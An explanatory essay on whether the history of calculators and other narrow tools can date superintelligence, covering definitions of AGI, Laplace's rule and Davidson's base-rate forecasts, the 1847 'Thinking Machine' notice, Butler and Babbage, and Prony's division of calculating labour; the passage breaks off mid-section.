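# Can the history of calculators and other narrow tools date the arrival of superintelligence?

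## The question and the terms it needs

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person and is almost never wrong, yet few people would call it an early superintelligence. Calculators, chess programs and other machines that do one thing very well still come up in arguments about when machines will surpass humans at everything. Some people reason that machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for a very long time and little followed, so superintelligence must be far off. Others see machines taking over one mental task after another and conclude that superintelligence is near, or that part of it is already here.

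Part of the difficulty in dating superintelligence is defining it. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an AI Myths web page critical of such forecasts, points out that if the term means only exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator qualifies. A drug-sniffing dog arguably does too, so any argument about dates needs a stricter definition.

### The terms

A narrow tool is a machine that performs only one kind of mental task, such as arithmetic or chess. The calculator is a familiar example. The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses the similar term "narrow AI" for a system that performs defined tasks to address a specific problem.

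General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, observes that calculators could add and multiply much faster than a person but still could not replace an accountant. Accountants use general intelligence when they notice that an invoice looks wrong, or work out what a new tax rule means for a client with poor records. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether people are fully general, and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat generality as a matter of degree. Humans cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep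 sea. Still, chess programs and calculators are narrower than people on almost any measure.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Think of an office temp in software form, able to do the bookkeeping this week and plan the warehouse move next week without anyone rebuilding it in between. Definitions differ on the details:

- ISO/IEC ask only for satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, though they note a stronger usage that covers every task a human can perform.
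- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adds a price. The system must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

These differences can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work, but 69 years is still a large gap between two targets that a casual reader might take to be the same.

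Superintelligence is the most demanding of these terms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, explicitly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. An everyday example might be an adviser that is better at medicine than the best doctor in the country and better than your oldest friend at explaining why your sister is angry with you.

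A calculator easily meets the "greatly exceeds" part of this definition but not the "virtually all domains" part. In a lecture critical of Bostrom, Wilks (2019) explains that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom makes the same point about calculators in the book. A machine can therefore be superhuman at arithmetic without being a superintelligence. This doesn't settle whether such machines are evidence about when a superintelligence will arrive.

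A milestone is a task that people take as a sign of progress towards general intelligence once a machine masters it. An example would be booking a restaurant table by telephone without the restaurant noticing anything odd. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Few people think a phone is intelligent because it recognises their face. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as specialised systems master new tasks. People disagree over whether the AI effect is unfair to the machines or a reasonable lesson about the task, but either way, nobody can settle whether a forecast came true if the criteria change whenever a machine meets them.

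### Three claims in one analogy

The argument "Machines already beat us at arithmetic, so one day they will beat us at everything" combines three claims that need different evidence.

The possibility claim is that a superintelligence can exist at all. The calculator supports this a little, because it shows that at least one kind of mental work needs no brain and that the best human performance at that work is not a natural ceiling. But arithmetic may be an unusually easy case, since its rules are few and people wrote them down completely long ago. A calculator does not show that one system could also surpass the best humans in wisdom or social skill. Forecasters do not always take the possibility for granted. Davidson gives a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and one contributor to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a detailed forecasting model, thinks such models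 are only appropriate for people who have first asked whether AGI is possible.

The stepping-stone claim is that narrow tools are steps towards superintelligence. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, expected narrow AI to become gradually less narrow as engineers combined more and more methods. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale with narrow tools at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a related worry of the AI researcher François Chollet, that with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general reasoning ability. On that view, a machine could keep gaining skills for a long time without becoming able to reason generally.

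Recent AI systems make a single scale look doubtful because their ability is jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Metz reports that in the summer of 2025, AI systems answered five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Metz also reports that gaps like this often close quickly, so this one is weak evidence of a permanent limit. But it shows that a machine can excel at a hard task while failing an easy one, which makes any one success hard to read as a position on a scale.

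"Step" is also ambiguous. An adding machine could be a step in the sense that the designers of later computers learned from it, which historians can check. That wouldn't make it a measurable fraction of a mind, an idea that makes sense only if there is a scale to measure it on.

The dating claim is that the history of narrow tools can be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Someone could accept the other two claims, that superintelligence is possible and that calculators were a step towards it, and still reject this one, because getting there might take fifty years or five hundred. Sceptics also make a dating claim when they argue that superintelligence must be far away because we have had superhuman calculators for generations. That forecast needs as much support as a forecast of early arrival.

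### Three ways to get a date

A forecaster has to add an assumption that connects the past to the future, because a list of things machines have learned to do contains no future date. There are three common ways to do this.

The **base rate** method treats the past as a run of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Davidson considers what someone should expect if they went into isolation in 1956, the usual founding date of AI as a field, and have since heard only how much effort went into research each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

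Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in N. In the version Davidson favours, after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in (N + n). The mathematician Laplace's classic rule is the case where N is 2. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failed years, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year, and about 20% for the whole period up to 2036.

With Laplace's rule, the estimate depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting. Davidson finds that the 20% becomes 43% if the count starts in 2000, and 7% if it starts in 1800. So the estimate depends on whether building calculating machines counts as trying to build AGI.

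But Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which is a serious flaw. Davidson therefore picks a lower first-year chance by looking at a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. One such class is ambitious technologies that a scientific field is openly trying to build. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The start date now matters much less, since the same formula gives roughly 3% counting from 1800 and 5% counting from 2000. The record of failure matters less too, since 64 failed years only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The low forecast comes almost entirely from the initial choice of 1 in 300. This counts against the sceptic's argument from generations of calculators, because a long run of failures is weak evidence if nobody should have expected quick success.

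Davidson also counts attempts by researchers' working years and by computing power, and arrives at a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Davidson deliberately leaves out how close machines have come. When attempts are calendar years, a year of enormous progress and a year of none each count as one failure. Davidson lists this omission among the method's weaknesses and says that some people consider the missing evidence the most important.

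A forecaster can **extend a trend to a threshold** by taking a quantity that has been growing steadily, deciding what level would count as arrival, and calculating when the curve gets there. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a simple example. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion, more than half of the world's economic output, revenue has to grow 5,000-fold. At that pace it takes six years, until around the end of 2031.

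The forecasters themselves find something silly in this, since every earlier technology boom eventually levelled off, and they add that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI. The vague threshold matters less because the curve is so steep. Lowering the threshold tenfold makes the predicted date only about twenty months earlier. If revenue grew by half each year instead, the same change would make the date more than five years earlier, so a forecast based on a slower trend needs a much more exact threshold.

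The shape of the curve can matter more than either. The main forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* projects the trend in AI time horizons forward. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The threshold is a guess at the horizon an AI would need to replace all the coders on an AGI project. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, which produces the time-horizon data, a single assumption about whether the growth speeds up could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049.

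For superintelligence, the forecaster must also put a number on Bostrom's word "greatly". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* requires the machine's lead over the best humans to be twice their lead over the median professional, in nearly every kind of mental work. That threshold is definite, but it is less clear how anyone would measure those gaps outside fields like chess, where players have ratings.

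The forecaster can also estimate what share of the distance machines have already covered and project the rest from the pace so far. To measure that distance, Hendrycks and colleagues offer an AGI score from 0% to 100%, with ten points for each of ten mental abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. That is a gain of 30 points in about two years, and at the same pace the remaining 43 would take about three more.

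This calculation depends on the assumption that every point represents an equal distance. One of the hundred points is for doing basic arithmetic quickly and accurately. A pocket calculator could reasonably be given that point, but it would be strange to conclude that its inventors had covered a hundredth of the distance to AGI. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the abilities lets strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), both models would score 0% on the same test results. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be badly impaired.

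Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of weights would be arbitrary, because there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into one scale. They conclude that the climb to general intelligence has "no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark". This seems right about intelligence in the abstract. But a particular set of tests does have a top score, and a forecaster can sensibly try to predict when a machine will reach it. The forecaster then has to argue separately that such a machine would be what people were asking about.

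## The 1847 calculator notice and what it says about dates

In 1847 *The Primitive Expounder*, a religious periodical in Michigan, printed a short notice that began "A Thinking Machine!" and described a calculator with a crank. The notice is an early case of a narrow tool leading someone to imagine a superintelligence, and people have since used it to argue about when one will arrive.

### The notice

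Most of the text came from another paper, the *Common School Advocate*. Its editor had stopped for the night on the way to Cincinnati, at a place where a man from the city was showing a machine that would supposedly make thinking unnecessary. It added, subtracted, multiplied and divided when someone turned a crank, and the man claimed it was just as useful for fractions and higher mathematics. The editor expected the machine to do "incalculable injury" in schools, because pupils who could get answers by turning a crank would no longer have to exert their minds.

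The *Expounder*'s writer then asked who could be sure that better versions of the machine would not "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and go on to produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". The writer doesn't mention having seen the machine, so the boldest idea in the notice may come from someone who had only read about it.

Readers today know the notice from modern transcriptions, and later accounts name R. Thornton as its author. Both are hard to check against the original. Access Genealogy describes the periodical as a publication of the Universalist Church that appeared in Jackson and Ann Arbor between 1843 and 1848. It became *Expounder of primitive christianity* in 1848, and a library record for the new title lists only issues from that year.

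It is also hard to tell how serious the writer was. The exclamation marks and the "who knows" suggest that the notice was at least partly a joke. It is very easy to read too much into it. Bullock, writing about Babbage and the early history of machine intelligence, warns that modern ideas can distort our view of what people in the past thought they were doing.

Taken at face value, the argument skips a step. A more perfect calculator would be faster or less likely to jam, but planning its own repairs would require a different ability, such as working out why a gear was slipping. Calling both "perfection" obscures the difference between doing one task better and doing a new one. The next step in the argument is more reasonable. A machine that could fix its own shortcomings might well outgrow its makers, and the statistician I. J. Good later made a similar case about computers.

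The gap was easier to miss in 1847 because the people in the story called solving a sum "thinking." If arithmetic is thinking, a calculator already thinks, and a superintelligence is just a much better calculator.

The writer gave no date, not even a rough one, so perfected machines could have been ten years away or a thousand. The notice therefore can't count as a failed forecast, although people have sometimes treated it as one.

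### Butler, Babbage and Lovelace

Others at the time had similar thoughts about machinery in general. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) quote Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*, whose narrator finds the sight of "machines making machines" mysterious and even awful. They also trace the idea through the decades after Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859.

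The best-known example is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. Butler started from the lever, the wedge and the screw, and observed that machines had developed much faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He thought people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

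Butler argued from a rate of change, which is the start of a trend forecast, but he never said what quantity was growing or how much of it a machine would need to overtake us. The closest he came to a date was "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", which could mean a hundred years or several thousand.

Butler may not have fully believed it either. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the preface to the second edition, he hinted that the chapters on machines illustrated "the specious misuse of analogy". He told Darwin that his real target was a 1736 book defending religion by analogy with nature. The Victorian scholar Herbert Sussman suggests that Butler meant to be whimsical but may also have been genuinely interested in the idea that living things are a kind of machine.

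An article in *Harper's Weekly* of 7 June 1873, quoted in American Heritage's *Foreseeing the Computer*, comes closer to the calculator argument. Its writer recalled interviewing Charles Babbage, the British mathematician who had invented a calculating machine in the 1820s and had recently died. Babbage believed that such machines could carry out the most complex processes in mathematics and "find out perfect play at chess", which generations of players had failed to do. The interviewer wondered, if machines could so far surpass people "in one department", "why not in others?"

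That is a good question but a weak argument, because chess, like arithmetic, has short, complete rules. A machine's mastery of both would be little evidence that it could master diplomacy, where nobody can write the rules down. Babbage's own prediction was safer because it covered only tasks with clear rules. Machines later beat the best chess players, though perfect play is a higher standard than winning. The article quotes no date from Babbage, and the interviewer speculated only about "future generations".

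Ada Lovelace took a very different view in 1843, in her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a machine that would run on punched cards. MIT Technology Review quotes her idea that such a machine could "act upon other things" besides numbers, for example by composing music. But she held that the Engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This would rule out the *Expounder*'s machine, which has to come up with a repair plan that nobody gave it. Lovelace expected less of the Engine than the *Expounder*'s writer expected of a calculator with a crank, although the Engine was the more capable machine. People could have used it for many tasks, so it was not a narrow tool.

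Her objection works well against a machine that follows fixed steps, but less well against one that learns. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine to a debating society in Cambridge. According to Taylor and Dorin, its brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine would associate things that happened together. Its builders would know how to order it to learn without knowing what it would learn. Marshall also imagined the machine making slightly varied copies of itself, so that natural selection could improve the design.

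Marshall proposed a mechanism where the *Expounder*'s writer had left a gap, but it didn't help with the date. He gave the brain "an indefinite number of wheels", and nobody in 1867 could have said how many it would take. Lovelace's objection doesn't provide a date either. If it holds for every possible machine, no machine will ever have original ideas, but if it holds only for machines that follow fixed instructions, the date depends on when someone builds another kind.

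### Whether an early alarm makes later ones premature

In a 2011 online forum discussion of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress accelerates beyond human control, one commenter called the 1847 notice "a bit freaky". The commenter reasoned that if someone predicted the singularity more than 150 years ago, today's predictions that it is imminent are probably far off. We laugh at the phrase "thinking machine" because we know how far arithmetic is from thought, even if arithmetic operations are enough to build thought in the end. The commenter suspected that people discussing machine intelligence in 2011 were underestimating the distance to thought in the same way.

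Someone replied that an idea that hasn't worked after ten years might still work after 170. The Wright brothers were right to expect heavier-than-air flight, even though people who expected it 400 years ago were wrong.

The reply is correct that other people's failed hopes did not make the Wrights wrong, because the Wrights' chances depended on their gliders, their wind-tunnel measurements and a light enough engine. But someone picked flight as an example because it worked. People also spent centuries on perpetual motion machines, which will never work. The flight example shows that success can follow a long wait, but not whether today's AI researchers are more like the Wrights or more like someone who tried to fly by jumping off a tower in 1611.

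Another way to test the first commenter's inference is to ask how likely the 1847 notice would be under different arrival dates. The chance that a Michigan periodical would print a remark about thinking machines in 1847 should be about the same whether superintelligence arrives in 2035 or 2235. The writer was reacting to a crank calculator and knew nothing that would differ between the two cases.

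By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence was under the first hypothesis divided by how likely it was under the second. Here the ratio is about one, so the odds barely change. Someone who already thought 2235 was four times as likely as 2035 should still think so.

There is a better argument close by, which concerns how much weight to give the alarms of today. Here is an example with invented numbers:

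- Before hearing any alarms, a forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival within ten years. She thinks people would certainly raise the alarm if arrival were near, and that there would be a 20% chance of an alarm if it were far off. Hearing one raises her estimate to about 36%.
- Then she reads about 1847, 1863 and 1873. She decides that people are quick to raise this alarm, and that the chance of hearing one is 80% even when arrival is far off. The same alarm now raises her estimate from 10% to only about 12%.

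So the early alarms can make later ones much weaker evidence, but they can't lower her estimate below her initial 10%. They also matter only for later alarms that resemble them. A forecaster today who points to measured performance on a wide range of tasks has evidence that the *Expounder*'s writer lacked.

The early alarms are also hard to count, because they were not independent of each other. The narrator of an 1879 book by George Eliot, which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, says that such ideas "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs". The count also depends on who compiles the list. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, begins with Butler in 1863 and leaves out the 1847 notice.

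### A base rate from Laplace's rule

The notice could also matter as the start of a long record of failure. Laplace's rule, which he illustrated with the chance of another sunrise, turns such a record into a probability.

After n years in which nobody builds a superintelligence, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in (n + 2), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the year after that it is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When you multiply these fractions over m years, nearly everything cancels and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success at some point in those m years is whatever remains:

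m / (n + m + 1)

For the ten years from 2026, m is 10. The answer then depends only on n, which is set by the year the attempts supposedly began. The last column of the table uses Davidson's preferred 1 in 300, instead of Laplace's 50%, as the chance of success in the first year.

| Start of the count | Failed years | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1645, Blaise Pascal's adding machine | 381 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
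| 1847, the *Expounder*'s notice | 179 | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 1956, the founding of AI as a field | 70 | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| 2012, a neural network's clear win in an image-recognition contest | 14 | 40% | 3.1% |

Laplace's rule gives 2.6% if the first attempt was in 1645 and 40% if it was in 2012. A sceptic or an enthusiast can therefore pick the starting date that suits their view without knowing anything about how today's machines work.

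There is little reason to start counting from 1847. The man with the calculator wanted people to use it, and the *Expounder*'s writer was only musing. Pascal's machine is not a much better starting point, since he built it to help his father with tax calculations. None of them was trying to build a general mind, and a year in which nobody tries is only weak evidence that building one is difficult.

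The history of flight shows how much evidence the rule leaves out. At the start of 1903, it would have given a 3.3% chance of success within ten years if the count began in 1611, or 8.7% if it began in 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft. The Wrights flew in December 1903. One surprise doesn't refute the rule, because things with a 3% chance do happen. But in 1902 the Wrights' gliders were already much better evidence than the number of years since 1611.

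The rule also doesn't account for how hard the goal is. Superintelligence is a more demanding goal than AGI, yet someone who counts both from 1956 and thinks neither exists yet gets 12.3% for each. They would get the same figure for a time machine if somebody had started work on one in 1956.

Even the number of failed years is debatable. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we are now in the singularity" and described a gradual process without a single tipping point. A rule that counts each year as either a success or a failure cannot represent a gradual arrival.

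### How Davidson chooses a starting date

Davidson proposes starting the count at a time when earlier failures are very weak evidence about the chance of later success. Davidson mainly uses 1956 but also tries 1945, for the first digital computer, and 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Another candidate is 1650, five years after Pascal's machine and roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

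Someone could argue that the count should start even earlier, in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since society began. The table gives Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

| First-year chance | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1945 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
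| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Moving the start from 2000 to 1650 changes the top row a lot and the bottom row hardly at all. Davidson explains why with an example about rain. You arrive in an unfamiliar country and see ten dry days. If you first thought the chance of rain on any day was 1 in 2, you should now think it is 1 in 12. If you first thought it was 1 in 50, you should move only to 1 in 60, because you already expected ten dry days.

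The same goes for calculators. In Davidson's favoured version of the model, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means an even chance of success within 299 years, or by 2146 if we count from 1847. Someone who starts with this expectation should not be surprised by 179 years without success. Davidson concludes that to get an estimate much below 5% for 2036, a forecaster must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

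Davidson calls the very low forecasts in the 5000 BC column misleading because they count a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the computer age, although technology now changes far faster. Davidson therefore gives earlier years less weight in three alternative ways, according to world population, economic growth or technological progress (with French income per person as a proxy). The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 attempts instead of nearly 7,000. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the forecast rises from about 0.2% to about 3%.

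This also weakens the argument from 1847. A year in the 1850s, with no electronic computers and no field of AI research, should count for less than a year today. If each year before 1956 counted for a fifth of a modern one, Laplace's rule would give about 9.7% for the next ten years instead of 5.3%. The one-fifth is only an illustration, but anyone who starts in 1847 has to choose a weight for the early years and defend it.

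Davidson also drops calendar years altogether in some versions. One version counts an attempt each time the total years that researchers have worked on AI grow by 1%, and another counts one each time the computing power behind the largest AI system grows by 1%. Both quantities were growing fast, so many attempts fall in the years up to 2036. The central estimate is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power. The 15% estimate is higher partly because Davidson gives more weight to a late start in that version.

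For the overall estimate of 8%, Davidson puts 85% of the weight on a 1956 start and 15% on a 2000 start. For the high estimate of 18%, Davidson puts 80% on 2000, assumes a higher first-year chance, and gives more weight to computing power. Davidson acknowledges choosing these weights by intuition, so the model can show the disagreement over starting dates but can't settle it.

### Objections to the model

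Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explained the study in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022). The article describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are separate attempts that either succeed or fail, like coin tosses. A commenter on the forum version called the model "useless", objecting that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones.

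Laplace's rule is certainly vulnerable here. If each year is one attempt, the rule implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. If each attempt lasts two years, the figure is 83%, and if it lasts a month, 99%. Davidson avoids this by first choosing a plausible chance over a longer period, such as 10% in the first twenty years, and then working out the chance per attempt. With monthly attempts there are more of them but each is less likely to succeed, and the forecast stays almost the same. (After a long record of failure the unit hardly matters even for Laplace. Counting in months from 1847 still gives 5.3%.)

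Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success then starts much lower, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades these models agreed with the simpler one to within a factor of two, because they too assume no knowledge of how many steps remain. So "useless" seems too strong. The commenter does have a point about the first trial, though, since people can agree on every historical fact about Pascal and Babbage and still disagree about whether either was attempting AGI.

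Another objection implies an earlier date. A reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's study, argued that few people wondered about the timing of AI in 1847 and very many do now. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. A typical person who asks should therefore expect to be doing so shortly before AI arrives.

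This reasoning would have led the *Expounder*'s writer to a badly wrong conclusion, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is only that most people who use it will be right. The argument is weakest in assuming that interest keeps growing until AI arrives. Interest could also peak and fade because people got bored or lost money. Most of the people asking would then live near the peak of a fad, and AI could still be centuries away.

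Leaving out how close machines have come to AGI also skews the model's near-term figures. In 2021 Davidson thought this made them too high, because the best AI systems were then far from AGI. Given the progress since, it probably now makes them too low.

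## How arithmetic stopped counting as intelligence

The *Expounder* could imagine a calculator growing into a mind partly because people in 1847 still described doing sums as thinking. A century later, that description sounded odd. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, by the historian of science Lorraine Daston, traces how calculation lost its status as an intellectual activity and became a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970. The change began in a French government office where people calculated with quill pens, before any machine could do the work reliably.

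### Making logarithms like pins

In 1791 the engineer Gaspard de Prony became director of the office that was supposed to survey France for a new land tax. The revolutionary government was also introducing the metric system, which split a right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 and so made the old trigonometric tables useless. Prony's superiors wanted new tables on a scale nobody had attempted, along with the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so astronomers and navigators used them constantly.

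Prony did not expect to live long enough to finish the job by the usual methods. Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a notice from 1824, recalled opening a copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour. Smith reckoned that ten people who split up the steps of pin-making could make 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained person working alone might barely make one. Prony decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins", and divided his staff into three tiers:

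- Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out the first row of numbers on each sheet.
- Seventy or eighty workers filled in the remaining rows. They needed to know only how to add, subtract and write legibly.

Addition and subtraction were enough because of a technique called the method of differences. In a table of squares, for example, the square of 10 is 100, the gap to the next square is 21, and the gaps grow by 2 each time. Someone with those three numbers can continue the table without knowing what a square is. They add 21 to 100 to get 121, add 2 to 21 to get the next gap, 23, and add that to 121 to get 144.

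In general, if u is an entry in the table, Δu is the gap to the next entry and Δ²u is the gap between neighbouring gaps, each new row comes from the row above it:

new u = old u + old Δu

new Δu = old Δu + old Δ²u

With squares, the gap between gaps, Δ²u, is always 2. With logarithms no gap stays exactly constant, but if you keep taking gaps between gaps, you soon reach numbers that barely change from row to row. Prony's workers could treat the last of these gaps as constant for up to 200 rows. Small errors built up, so the middle tier then supplied a fresh starting row.

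Each worker did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and the bottom tier produced about 99% of the numbers in the tables. Prony called their operations "purely mechanical". He also said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence", whose existence was, so to speak, automatic.

Prony seems to have embellished this story. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, went through the surviving manuscripts and salary lists and found that the calculations began only in 1793, and that probably no more than 20 or 25 people ever worked on them at once. By 1832, Prony had raised his own figure to between 150 and 200.

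Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, also used the pay records and is harsher. On this account, eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators finished a first version in 1795, but it had many errors, often from wrongly carried digits. About 45 people then spent two and a half years recalculating and checking everything. Nobody ever published the full tables.

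Prony's remark about limited intelligence calls for some caution. He gave no count of errors for each worker, and he was writing about thirty years later, when he still hoped to see the tables in print. The work was also less mechanical than he made it sound. Roegel notes that the instructions left a lot unspecified, including how to round, and that some workers may have kept extra digits on their own initiative because this gave better results.

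Whether it had twenty workers or eighty, Prony's office showed that people could produce most of a logarithm table without understanding logarithms, as long as someone else had planned the work.

### From mechanical people to machines

Calling this work "mechanical" was partly a comment on the people who did it. In *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, an interview with Gross (2020), Daston explains that medieval scholars contrasted the mechanical arts, such as farming and cooking, with the liberal arts taught at universities, which included arithmetic. By Shakespeare's time "mechanical" was an insult for a whole class of people, which is why the clumsy amateur actors in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are called "rude mechanicals". The mathematician Condorcet, who died in 1794, advised against learning multiplication tables by rote because that would be merely mechanical. Arithmetic was already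 losing its standing as a liberal art and coming to be seen as mechanical work.

In 1822 Babbage suggested that machinery could replace the bottom tier of Prony's project, leaving people only to copy down the results. Ten years later he wrote that this tier's work "may almost be termed mechanical", and he used the project as his main proof that the division of labour applies to mental as well as physical work.

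His reasoning was roughly that Prony's workers got the right answers without understanding them, so a device with no understanding could do this part of the job too. That argument is sound for the bottom tier, and Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the same row-by-row additions. But it doesn't show that a machine could do the work of the other two tiers, whose members had to choose the formulas and break them into steps. Daston thinks the middle tier deserves more attention than the bottom one, because its members created the algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, that let other people and eventually machines do the rest.

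Babbage's argument was about what a machine could do and gave no date, but his supporters made it sound as if the machine would be ready soon. *The calculating engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review*, reported that the design was complete and part of the engine was already working. One modern edition credits this article to Babbage, although the article praises him in the third person.

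The article also answered people who took the delays as a sign that the engine would never work. James Watt had taken about twenty years to improve the steam engine, which already existed when he started, while Babbage was inventing something new. This argument from a reference class was a fair reply to the doubters, but it didn't show that Babbage's engine was nearly finished.

Babbage never completed his Difference Engine. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, built a machine of the same type in 1853, but it was never mass-produced. Babbage relied on manual calculation for the logarithm tables he published in 1827, as Roegel points out in an introduction to a reconstruction of them. In 1905 a survey of calculating machines still placed Babbage's more ambitious design, the Analytical Engine, in "fairyland".

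### The slow spread of calculators

Simpler calculators took a long time to catch on as well. Blaise Pascal tried to sell his adding machine in the 1640s with little success. He suggested that users check its results by hand, so it saved them little work. For the next two centuries, inventors' machines remained expensive, hard to build and unreliable.

The first mechanical calculator sturdy enough to manufacture and sell successfully was the Arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820. He and his firm sold only 500 of them between 1821 and 1865. Wide use began in the 1870s, and by 1910 about 18,000 were in use around the world. Insurance companies, the main customers, complained that the machines often broke down and took skill to operate. One insurer, Prudential, had a workshop just for repairing them.

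By the 1910s calculating machines were normal equipment in insurance offices, census bureaus and railway administrations. Scientists were slower to adopt them. A 1933 survey by Louis Couffignal found that for scientific purposes most people still calculated in their heads, with the help of pen, paper and printed tables. Babbage had proposed replacing human calculators 111 years earlier, so a forecaster in 1822 could have been right that machines would do this work but wrong by a century about when.

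This record also weakens the sceptic's claim that machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for nearly four hundred years. Pascal's machine was not superhuman in any useful sense if a person had to check its answers. According to Daston, people came to treat automatic calculation as accurate in the 1920s. If the count starts in 1920 instead of 1645, Laplace's rule gives an 8.5% chance of superintelligence in the ten years from 2026, up from 2.6%. Neither figure deserves much trust, but the lower one depends on counting more than two centuries when the machines were not very good at arithmetic.

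### What the machines left for people to do

When machines arrived, they shifted mental work more than they eliminated it. Daston's best example is the *Nautical Almanac*, the British tables that sailors used to find their position. Its office began using calculating machines in earnest around 1930, under its superintendent, Leslie Comrie.

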